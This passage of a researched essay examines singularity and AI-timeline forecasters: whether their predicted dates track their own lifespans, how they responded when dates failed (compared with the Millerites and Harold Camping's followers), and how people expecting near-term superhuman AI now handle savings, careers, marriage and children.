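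Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they picture a part of the future they might live to see. This explanation doesn't involve fear of death.

The best-known forecasters do look suspicious at first.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date given | Years ahead | Age they turn that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | 16 | 62 |
| Good | 1970 | 1994 | 24 | 78 |
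| Moravec | 1988 | 2028 | 40 | 80 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 | 79 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 2033 | 36 | 60 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 | 41 |
| Kurzweil (human-level AI) | 2005 | 2029 | 24 | 81 |
| Kurzweil (singularity) | 2005 | 2045 | 40 | 97 |

Four of the eight predicted dates fall when the forecaster is between 78 and 81, about the age to which a man in his forties or fifties can expect to live. Vinge died at 79, in March 2024. Yudkowsky is the clear exception, because he could have been wrong by forty years and still lived to see a singularity. He was worried about his grandparents when he gave his "cast-iron guarantee" against dying of old age.

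Eight famous forecasts are too few to show whether the pattern is real, and a larger test did not find it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Only 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017 under that rule.

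For 55 predictions, the researchers could also estimate when the forecaster would die. They subtracted that year from the predicted one, so a forecaster who expected AI at the end of their life would score zero. Only 12 of the 55 scores, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero, compared with about 18 per cent if the scores had been spread evenly from 30 years below zero to 30 years above. In a rougher check, which assumed that most people die at 80, 31 forecasters expected AI within their lifetimes and 34 did not.

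A later analysis, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, compared the forecasters' ages with how many years away they predicted AI to be, and found practically no correlation (−0.017). If people chose dates near the end of their lives, older forecasters would give much nearer dates, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

But these tests concern human-level AI, while Maes studied predictions about copying minds into computers. A machine that can do a person's job doesn't save anybody from dying, so forecasters have less reason for wishful thinking about its date. AI Impacts points out that the law could still hold for mind copying and the singularity, so Maes may well have been right about the people she studied.

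Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They suspected that this distance is convenient for forecasters, because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers. The pattern might also explain what Maes saw, because a fifty-year-old who always expects AI in twenty years will name the year they turn seventy, whatever they think about death.

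The study mistakenly concluded that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. The authors had misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and Kurzweil, Moravec and Good all appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there were still good reasons to distrust the experts, because they disagreed widely and many of their earlier forecasts had failed.

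When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, the predictions still clustered, but less strongly, with 36 per cent of them falling between 10 and 25 years ahead. The share was 54 per cent among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 47 per cent among futurists and 27 per cent among other AI researchers.

The collection is also a biased sample, because it includes only people who chose to make a public prediction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compared them with similar people who had answered surveys and found that the survey answers tended to be about a decade later. People who think AI is near are more likely to work on it and to announce a date. That alone could produce many early dates, even if nobody adjusted a forecast to fit their own lifespan.

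### Do transhumanists lose hope as they age?

In 2012 an older LessWrong member warned the "youngsters" on the site that they would probably be let down in their forties and fifties, when they realised they would age and die like everyone else. Another member asked why, in that case, people of that age did not suddenly start predicting a singularity centuries away. He suggested checking the site's surveys, which asked for both age and the expected date of the singularity.

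The survey from the year before suggests that many of the young did not expect to be saved from ageing. Half the respondents were 25 or younger, and the median date for the singularity was 2080. A 25-year-old with another fifty years to live would die in 2061, nineteen years before that date. In 2009 the median date had been 2067, so it had slipped thirteen years in two years.

In a later survey of machine-learning researchers, the more experienced ones gave slightly later dates for human-level AI. This could reflect mild disillusionment, but the relationship was so weak that it could easily be chance. More's hopes for medicine faded gradually as the forecasts failed. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, however, was written by someone who had been a transhumanist since the late 1980s, was about to turn 55, and had never stopped believing that people should try to reverse ageing. Both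 were still involved enough to write about it, whereas people who lost hope completely probably stopped reading the mailing lists and filling in the surveys.

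## What did people do when the dates passed?

The years 2008 and 2010, the Singularity Institute's two best guesses, passed without a singularity, and so did 2020, the end of its range. None of the early forecasters had named a day, so there was no single moment when everyone had to admit the mistake. Several people changed their minds years before their date arrived. Some disowned their forecasts or moved the date. Others lost interest, or still hoped for superhuman AI but came to fear it.

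### Disowning a forecast or moving its date

On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. Another version of the notice called his writing from 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The 2001 cut-off covers most of his early singularity predictions, including the "cast-iron guarantee" of July 2001.

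But in late 2002, when 2008 was still more than five years away, he turned against his own plan to build AI quickly, so he was not reacting to a missed date. Because he rejects all the early writing at once, a visitor can't tell whether he gave up the dates, the reasoning behind them or something else. One reader asked which of his ideas on AI had turned out wrong and what had replaced them. Someone answered by describing his old belief that a superintelligence would discover true moral values, which has nothing to do with timing. The notice should stop people from quoting what he wrote at nineteen as if he still agreed with it. Anyone who wants to learn from the mistakes has to go through the failed dates one by one, as Garfinkel did with some of them in 2022.

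Other people kept the forecast and changed the year. Good did this in 1970, eight years before his first date. Kurzweil's readers did the same with his forecasts. In December 2008 Yudkowsky posted a list of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and readers scored them. One counted nine of the 31 predictions as correct on a generous reading and two on a strict one. Another gave Kurzweil six out of seven for purely technical predictions, but five out of 24 for those that depended on what people would do with the technology.

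Kurzweil's defenders argued that a mobile phone should count as a computer, or that exponential growth would deliver much of the missing progress in the final year. Some of these excuses were fair. For example, dictation software had improved a great deal, but most people preferred to type. Still, Kurzweil's predictions about speech recognition, his own field, were especially poor. In 2023 another reader decided that the list didn't look bad, "just ahead of reality by some 20 years". Twenty years is a large error for a ten-year forecast. The same delay would move Kurzweil's singularity to 2065, when he would turn 117.

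### Vinge describes what failure would look like

Vinge was unusual in working out how he might be wrong before the period he had predicted was over. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for a talk that February, he still expected a singularity. But he pointed out that long-term planning is impractical if a singularity is coming and may matter a great deal if it isn't, so he thought the possibility that it wouldn't happen deserved some attention.

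His most plausible reason for failure was that nobody would ever work out how to write the software. In that case, he expected people to see the signs in roughly this order:

1. Human engineers go on writing software, and the most ambitious projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them.
2. Large automated systems fail too. A bug in automatic air traffic control, for example, might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once.
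3. Customers stop paying for faster chips that no one can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, even though they have not reached any physical limit.
4. Research on new materials for chips stagnates, and nanotechnology never arrives either.

People would be left with superb entertainment and enormous databases that they couldn't properly exploit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In 2040, he joked, nerds in old people's homes would wander around asking where the singularity was. (Leitl had made much the same joke about himself on the Extropians list seven years earlier.)

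He also recommended research on longer lives and self-supporting settlements in space for a world without a singularity. He wanted the research because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care about that future, and the settlements in case civilisation on Earth collapsed. These recommendations don't much help someone decide whether to save for retirement. His list of signs is more useful, because a believer could use it to check the forecast against events before the last date had passed. By 2026 the first sign looks wrong, since AI systems now finish large software projects themselves.

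### Losing interest

In a 2022 retrospective for Gizmodo, the Canadian writer George Dvorsky described drifting away from transhumanism. He had been a regular churchgoer until the attacks of September 2001, which revived his interest in science and philosophy. The change ended his marriage, and he took up Buddhism and then transhumanism. He co-founded a transhumanist association in Toronto, organised a conference there in 2004, and "thought of little else". He felt the movement had arrived when *Time* magazine's February 2011 cover gave 2045 as the year people would become immortal.

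By 2022 he barely wrote about the subject and had moved on to spaceflight. The predicted date of 2045 was still 23 years away. His work in the movement had led to a job at Gizmodo in 2012, so he had not given up a career for it.

Dvorsky asked other people from those years why the subject had faded. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher at Oxford, thought that much of the technology had become normal, and that wars and the financial crisis had made people pessimistic. He also said that "nothing gets older faster than future visions", and listed "imminent life extension" among the 1990s ideas that now look quaint. James Hughes, who ran an institute Dvorsky had helped to found, thought that transhumanists had split into smaller groups with clearer aims, including libertarians, social democrats and Mormons. All of them were still involved enough to answer a journalist's questions, so their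 answers may not explain why other members left.

### Keeping the hope and fearing the outcome

Mitchell Porter never left transhumanism, and his essay, *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, is the fullest account of the sacrifices a life organised around it could involve. He wanted to help bring the future about, and he thought he had the ability. For years he lived in shared houses and did as little paid work as he could, to leave time for his own projects. In 2007 he hoped to do a doctorate on how AIs might form values, using simulated minds in a very simple artificial world, but the idea was too close to science fiction to find support. He also tried to start a national movement for life extension and says that better-placed people shut him out. His lasting successes were all unpaid projects online. He writes that he is "still mostly starting from scratch" when it comes to attempting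 anything important.

Porter blames his situation on his lack of family connections, an early internet culture in which people gave their work away, a public that did not want much longer lives, and his own habit of giving up on a project after the first setback. He doesn't blame a forecast, and he might have lived the same way for poetry or a political cause. His essay shows that commitment to a distant goal can leave someone with few resources at 55, but it isn't evidence that he neglected a career because he expected to be rescued by a certain year.

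He now thinks that AI may very soon take over running civilisation, and that it could destroy people, push them aside or take them somewhere unexpected. He is working towards the third possibility.

The LessWrong essay that prompted the comment about cryonics and its "profound weight" is sadder, and ends with the line "I want to go home." Its author is much younger, and as a teenager about ten years earlier gave lectures on brain implants and gene editing. The author expected people to improve themselves step by step and keep control of the process, and saw superhuman AI as one exciting idea among many. The author had read Vinge and Bostrom and talked about the singularity in public, but says it had never felt like something that would really happen. Now the author expects to have less than ten years to live, and watches old friends still working on longevity as if there were time for it.

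This writer is mourning the slower, biological future they wanted, which has been displaced because superhuman AI seems to be coming sooner than expected. A doctor who replied had also put AI off until the late twenty-first century as "someone else's problem", but changed their mind in about 2022. The doctor put the chance of disaster at about 20 per cent, but did not miss the slower route because they thought AI would bring the same future sooner if it was safe. Another reader was still working on the biological route, trying to make human eggs from stem cells.

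### The study that said failure strengthens belief

Few of these people became more confident after a disappointment, contrary to what a famous book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), would predict. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect her followers first.

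The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now rang the newspapers and tried to win converts. The psychologists argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and have fellow believers around them, will defend it harder after events have refuted it. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

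In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, including a box of Festinger's papers that an archive had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been looking for converts all along. According to the book, none of more than fifty editors and publishers printed the group's first announcement, but a magazine printed it in September 1954 and a second letter in October. Martin told an observer that her job until the flood was to gather new followers. She spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December, and did the same with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after the saucers had missed an appointment. The book treats the first conversation as part of a period of little recruitment, but the second as a sign of growing zeal.

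Kelly's most damaging finding is that, on the night itself, the psychologists helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, one of the psychologists, had a high spiritual rank, and he had encouraged them. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his university job over his beliefs, followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered, "I've cut every bridge", and said that he couldn't afford to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message saying that the flood had been called off.

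The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and 24 later volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the prophecy. Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly's account. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses did not find that failed dates led to more recruiting, and several found that the groups lost members or enthusiasm. Kelly adds that scholars have overestimated how many groups survive, because a group that still exists is easier to study than one that has vanished. The same bias affects any history of the extropians.

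Kelly may push his argument slightly too far, since he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted, and all three leading believers went on studying messages from space. Laughead also told a magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a new explanation than an admission of error. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the wider theory. But *When Prophecy Fails* is no longer good evidence that believers usually respond to a missed date by believing more.

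### An experiment before a doomsday

Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy everything else five months later. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after the first date. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues used this implication to test whether his followers really believed him in *The Economics of Faith* (2012).

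In the two weeks before the date, the researchers recruited people leaving one of Camping's Bible classes in California. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who also expect a Judgment Day but do not claim to know when. Each participant looked at 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled those they would rather have in four weeks than $5 right away. Coin tosses decided whether the choices would count, and if they did, the researchers drew one of the amounts at random. Participants could therefore lose real money by pretending to be more certain than they were.

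| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Typical (median) sum needed to wait four weeks | $500 or more | $7 |
| Average | at least $487 | about $20 |

Twenty-two of the 23 followers preferred $5 at once to any later sum on offer. The other would have waited for $200. The researchers worked out how sure the 22 must have been. A typical Adventist wanted $7 to wait, and so valued a dollar in four weeks at 5/7 of a dollar today. If Camping's followers were no more impatient than that, someone who turned down $500 must have thought that the chance of being able to use it was no more than:

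5 ÷ (5/7 × 500) = 1.4%

They were therefore at least 98.6 per cent sure. By the same calculation, someone 70 per cent sure that money would soon be worthless would have accepted about $23 to wait.

The sample is small, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some thought the choice resembled gambling, or work on the Sabbath. People might also have taken the $5 because they distrusted the researchers, but the Adventists were willing to wait for cheques from the same researchers. Several followers said they were also making larger decisions because of the date. Newspapers reported that some believers had emptied their bank accounts or were winding up businesses.

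The researchers could not contact the participants again, so they read 1,538 messages on a public forum for believers from the months before and after the predicted date. About two hours after the predicted start, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would begin at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the clocks had gone forward, which allowed another hour. Members kept proposing new times until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. People who lost their faith had little reason to keep posting, so the forum probably makes the followers look more stubborn than they were.

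### What the Millerites did with their property

William Miller, a farmer from upstate New York, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in 1843 or 1844, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. According to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025), many of them gave away or abandoned property. The Harvard historian David Holland says in GBH's *Maybe You Noticed the World Didn't End in 1844* (2015) that some had sold everything.

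Historians have argued for a century about how the Millerites behaved. *The Historians and the Millerites* (Land, 1994) traces the popular picture to a 1924 book by Clara Endicott Sears, who used both documents from the time and memories people had passed on to her. She described Millerites giving away their goods, putting on white robes and waiting in graveyards, and textbooks repeated the stories. In 1944 Francis Nichol, an Adventist editor who openly wrote as the movement's defender, argued that the stories of robes and madness were hearsay. Many historians accepted his case, but a later researcher concluded that Nichol had sometimes deliberately misread the evidence.

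Some Millerites certainly acted on the date, because their own side recorded it with approval. *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers* (Froom, 1954), an Adventist history, describes believers selling property to pay for spreading the message and settling their debts so that nobody would lose money. The Adventist collection *Passion, Purpose & Power* reprints individual cases. Henry Bear let customers take his goods and refused their money. Ten days before the date, a newspaper reported that a Philadelphia tailor named Hough had closed his shop in honour of the "King of Kings".

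Silas Guilford, Miller's brother-in-law, mortgaged his farm for the cause and left twelve acres of potatoes in the ground to show his faith. An early snow covered them, and in the spring he dug them up in perfect condition and sold them for enough to pay off the mortgage. The story comes from his son, who told it to a boy, and it reached print in 1947. Adventists had more reason to preserve this story than one about a farmer who lost his land. Nobody has established how many Millerites gave up property or how many were ruined.

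### How far the comparison goes

Like these groups, a few early singularity believers made decisions they would not otherwise have made, and some found reasons why a failed forecast had nearly been right. But they did not go nearly as far. The LessWrong member who cut their retirement contributions still kept most of their savings in ordinary investments, while Camping's followers would not give up $5 to insure against being wrong.

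They were also less certain. Camping said that there was "no longer any question" about his date, whereas Vinge gave a 25-year window and described how his prediction might fail. Yudkowsky's guarantee of July 2001 is an exception, but another member of the list objected to it. Yudkowsky could not settle the matter, whereas many of Camping's followers stopped proposing new dates once he announced what had happened.

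The singularity predictions had no single prophet, but this distinguishes them from Miller's movement less than it first appears. According to the encyclopedia entry *Millerites*, most of Miller's followers rejected that name because they thought their faith rested on scripture, not on one man. Christianity Today reports that a follower worked out the October date and that Miller accepted it late.

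Transhumanists object to the comparison because they think they treat mistakes differently. Yudkowsky told Horgan that it is wiser to "just say 'Oops'" and admit to having been completely wrong than to give ground a little at a time, and that people should do this with religion. His notice about his early writing follows that advice more closely than the excuses readers kept finding for Kurzweil. A LessWrong member argued instead that billions of people already believe in some promise of eternal life, but their religions have done almost nothing to lengthen lives.

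A better objection is that evidence can support a forecast about technology even after its date has failed. The Millerites had no more reason to expect the end of the world on 23 October 1844 than they had ten years earlier. But by the end of 2020, the last year in the Singularity Institute's predicted range, computers could do many things they could not do in 2001. A person could reasonably conclude that the institute had been right about the direction of technology but wrong about the year. This defence depends on how good the evidence is, though, and believers can also use it to avoid ever giving up the forecast.

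The Adventists in the experiment belong to a church that grew out of Miller's movement and gave up setting dates. On average, they thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes, but a typical member asked for only $2 extra to wait a month for payment.

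## How do people who expect AI soon live now?

Most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early predicted dates for the singularity have passed, and he still isn't putting money into a retirement account. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), isn't either. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

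In October 2026, Fortune reported on a podcast in which Soares discussed his savings (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He said he did not save for retirement and had not contributed for a decade to the 401(k) he opened at Google. When the host asked whether he thought humans would probably be gone within ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". He added that he did not think this was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it.

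Soares's statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is better evidence than his unused Google retirement account. He left Google in 2014, and American workers can't keep paying into a former employer's plan, so those contributions would have stopped whatever he believed about AI.

In *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares confirm that they put no money into 401(k)s. But they say this "isn't very informative", because their investments and other outside income would support them if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. They consider their careers better evidence that they mean what they say. Soares took a job at MIRI for a third of his salary at Google. They say he did so because the problem seemed important and few people were working on it, and they do not mention a date for AI's arrival.

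They also answer critics who say that anyone so sure of doom should take out a huge thirty-year loan and never repay it. They write that no bank would lend to people who admitted they planned to spend it all and be dead before it was due, and that they are not willing to lie to get the money.

Such a loan would also be worth less than it sounds, because borrowers start repaying at once. Someone who borrowed $500,000 for thirty years at 7 per cent would pay about $3,330 a month. If the world ended after ten years, they would already have paid about $399,000 and would escape the remaining debt of about $429,000. Otherwise, they would have to keep paying for another twenty years.

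### Spending the savings or adding to them

By September 2025, Rob Price had interviewed people in and around the AI industry for Business Insider about how they were preparing. The Chinese blogger 不懂经 republished his report in translation as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Several researchers he interviewed had stopped saving for retirement and planned to use up their savings within a few years. One found it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until they were 60, when the world would be so different. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now publishes AI forecasts, said he had less money each year.

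Price also interviewed a young safety researcher, given the pseudonym Henry, who saw about a 50 per cent chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and had vowed not to date so he could concentrate on his work. In case safety efforts failed, he planned a shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurised plant-growing tent, with stacks of professional-grade air filters and three years' food. He expected it to cost less than $10,000, and later decided to buy land in California for something more permanent.

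Other people in the report spent money on parties, hard drugs or becoming more attractive, because they expected AI to make intelligence less valuable. An entrepreneur was taking advance orders for ready-made shelters at $39,000 each. *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, from Holistic News, pointed out that some people who warn of catastrophe also have something to sell.

Price was looking for people who had changed their lives, so his interviews can't show how common such changes are. Some stories are even weaker evidence. In October 2026 bloggers shared a report that AI researchers had taken up smoking because they expected AI to cure cancer before they died of it. 不懂经 and Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, both repeated the report without naming any of the smokers.

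Nielsen compared them with a documented case from the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, declined to join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because they did not believe they would live to collect from it. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92.

Forum members describe milder changes. On 18 November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong members, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, whether shorter timelines had led them to stop saving, work less or hurry through the things they wanted to do before superintelligence arrived. Neither of the first two people to reply had stopped saving. One argued that if AI might create a permanent underclass, people had a reason to keep saving so they could stay out of it. The other was being more careful with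 money, and reasoned that someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 per cent.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, have also used their forum to discuss whether to save for retirement. One recalled an AI researcher in London saying in 2022 that none of his colleagues paid more than the minimum into their pensions, despite the tax advantages. In early 2024 an Australian regretted ever having put money into a pension, after new models from Google and OpenAI arrived ahead of schedule. But several others replied that they were still contributing. One of them had sought counselling and taken antidepressants when their forecast for advanced AI moved about twenty years closer in a few months. That person was spending more freely, throwing more parties and moving into AI work, but had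 kept saving for retirement.

Another member of that forum suggested saving in proportion to the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement. Someone 70 per cent sure it will arrive by then would save 30 per cent of the normal amount. The member thought the right figure might be somewhat higher, and that a generous employer match could also raise it.

Some Americans avoid the choice by using a Roth account, which takes money they have already paid tax on. They can withdraw their contributions before retirement without paying tax again, though they may first have to move the money out of a workplace plan. One forum member argued that a Roth account beats an ordinary investment account even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, because the growth is not taxed as capital gains.

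In a LessWrong thread from about 2022, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a programmer said he had spent his twenties living as cheaply as possible so that he could retire early. With a timeline of five to ten years, he had started spending the money and trying things he used to be too inhibited to do. Another member still planned to retire early because having no savings would make them anxious, and their most drastic indulgence was a trip to Thailand that they were still planning. A third wrote that retirement planning and cryonics were pointless because everyone would be dead soon, while someone else thought cryonics had become more important. One optimist hardly thought about the subject and kept a broad share fund in case money still mattered.

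People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast, as Fox found among transhumanists in 2011. Elon Musk, who predicts that AI will surpass all humans combined by 2030, told listeners in January 2026 not to worry about "squirreling money away". According to Fortune, he thinks technology will make everybody too rich to need savings. The personal-finance blogger Financial Samurai (2026) expects AI to hold down wages and eliminate jobs, and therefore wants readers to save aggressively and own shares while they still have salaries.

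### How the authors of "AI 2027" moved their dates

Kokotajlo's decision to run down his savings depends on a forecast that he has publicly revised many times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), on which he is lead author, lays out a detailed scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development and becomes superhuman within a few years. Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

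The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to arrive. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median, the date by which they see a 50 per cent chance of AI arriving. When newspapers reported in early 2026 that the forecasters had pushed back their date for the end of the world, several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change.

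Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are the two authors with the longest records. The table gives their median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. They collected these medians in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The earliest entries are partly reconstructed from forecasts on related questions.

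| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said their timelines had shortened slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

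The largest change came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level their 2025 scenario had placed five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

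All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In January, Lifland's median was seven years later than that.

Someone who planned their spending around a predicted date for AGI would have had to change plans twice. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years", because he saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by about then. By January 2026 his median forecast was nearly four years past the end of that period, and by November he again thought AGI in 2027 was plausible.

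### Students and careers

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because, she told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* repeats her explanation that people die out in a large majority of the futures she considered. Few people in this history have tied a decision to a prediction so directly. She took a job with the Center for AI Safety, so she also left to work on the danger. Students who started in 2023 would normally graduate in 2027, so her classmates are now in their final year.

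*MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, a summary of the coverage, reports a different argument for leaving college from Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate. He argued that if AI will automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year from an already short career. That would be a reason to leave even if AI turned out to be safe. Jurković had also worked on the forecasts, and Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of an argument Jurković developed with Lifland.

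A third case is Adam Kaufman, who left his physics and computer science studies at Harvard to work on deceptive AI behaviour at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The personal blog post *No Fate But What We Make* calls these departures a "rare dropout wave", but names only Blair and Kaufman. It adds that half of Harvard undergraduates consider extinction from AI as urgent a risk as pandemics or nuclear war. Harvard would have noticed a mass departure, so nearly all of those students must have stayed.

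Others have changed jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soares told the podcast host that Coxon had contacted him a day or two earlier. Soares had advised him to think about organising his colleagues instead, and was "super glad" that Coxon ignored the advice.

In the 2022 LessWrong thread, a physicist was moving from particle physics to AI safety, partly to avoid dying along with everyone they knew. A recently qualified doctor in India was staying in medicine but had changed his plans. He preferred fields such as psychiatry, where he thought patients would still want a human, to radiology or surgery. He ruled out training that would take more than ten years, and hoped to become a citizen of a richer country before automation destroyed India's advantage in cheap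 labour. He expected AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone, and thought he could do nothing about either. He planned only for a slower future in which he would still need a job, though he thought that future less likely than not.

### Marriage and children

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in a blog post that, given AI timelines, a couple who marry today should probably expect about ten years of marriage. After strangers reacted with confusion and scorn, *Til death or the Singularity* (Cotra, 2026) explained what she meant. She thinks there will probably be millions or billions of AI agents within seven or eight years, each far better than the best humans at everything. At 31, she sees a one in six chance that AI will kill her before she turns 40. An ordinary American woman her age has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying from any cause by then.

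Her estimate still gives her good odds of reaching 40, and she expects marriages to be short mainly because of how life could change for those who survive. She expects them to be able to stop ageing, redesign their minds or copy themselves into computers, and thinks it almost meaningless to promise now to stay together for what could be millions of years. One partner might want to become a digital mind while the other did not, or both might prefer an AI companion. She therefore suggests that couples vow to stay together until "death or the Singularity". In a footnote she suggests a stricter promise of one normal lifespan together, perhaps fifty years as they experience it, even if one of them has to put off more radical changes.

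Cotra compares marrying now to a wedding before a war, and writes that she is grateful to have someone's hand to hold. She isn't advising against marriage. Her forecast changes what she thinks a couple should promise, but she doesn't say it has changed whether or whom she would marry. Others have acted on their forecasts. One participant in the 2022 thread, who saw a decent chance of being dead within ten years, got back together with a partner after a break-up. Another asked out the people he had a crush on, with good results, while Henry gave up dating.

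There is less evidence about decisions to have children. The Indian doctor intended to marry and have children, even though he thought they would probably not live past childhood. He reasoned that a short life could be worth living, because he would rather have lived and died at five than not have lived at all. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had raised doubts in 2001 about bringing a child into a pre-singularity world. Another member had started to look into AI safety work purely because they expected AI to kill their children or grandchildren. One effective altruist felt torn about having children. Price's report also mentions someone freezing a large number of eggs, which lets that person put off the choice for longer than most extropians could in 2001.

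### What surveys have measured

These accounts show that the belief can change what people do, but not how often it does. The closest measurement comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, but it concerns the much more common worry of losing one's job to AI.

Boston Fed economists added questions to a nationally representative survey of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. Among respondents with jobs, the share worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 per cent to just over 10 per cent (*Worker survey*, 2026). Among those with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14 per cent.

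*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) reports that the share of workers who agreed they would save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 per cent. The worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than the others to expect to save less, after adjustment for income, age, recent saving and other differences. Economists normally expect people who fear losing their income to save more while they still have it.

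The worried workers had not necessarily given up on the future. The paper suggests that many may already have been short of money, and its figures for 2025 support this. Among workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, 35 per cent expected to save less, compared with 11 per cent of those who could. But workers who were both worried and squeezed by prices were nearly twice as likely to expect to save less as those who were only squeezed by prices. The survey included few worried workers, at most about 130 in the second round, and people may not save what they expect to.

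Most importantly, nobody asked these workers whether they expected superhuman AI or the end of the world. Soares is sure that AI is dangerous, but he says he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy" and might have answered no to the question about his job.

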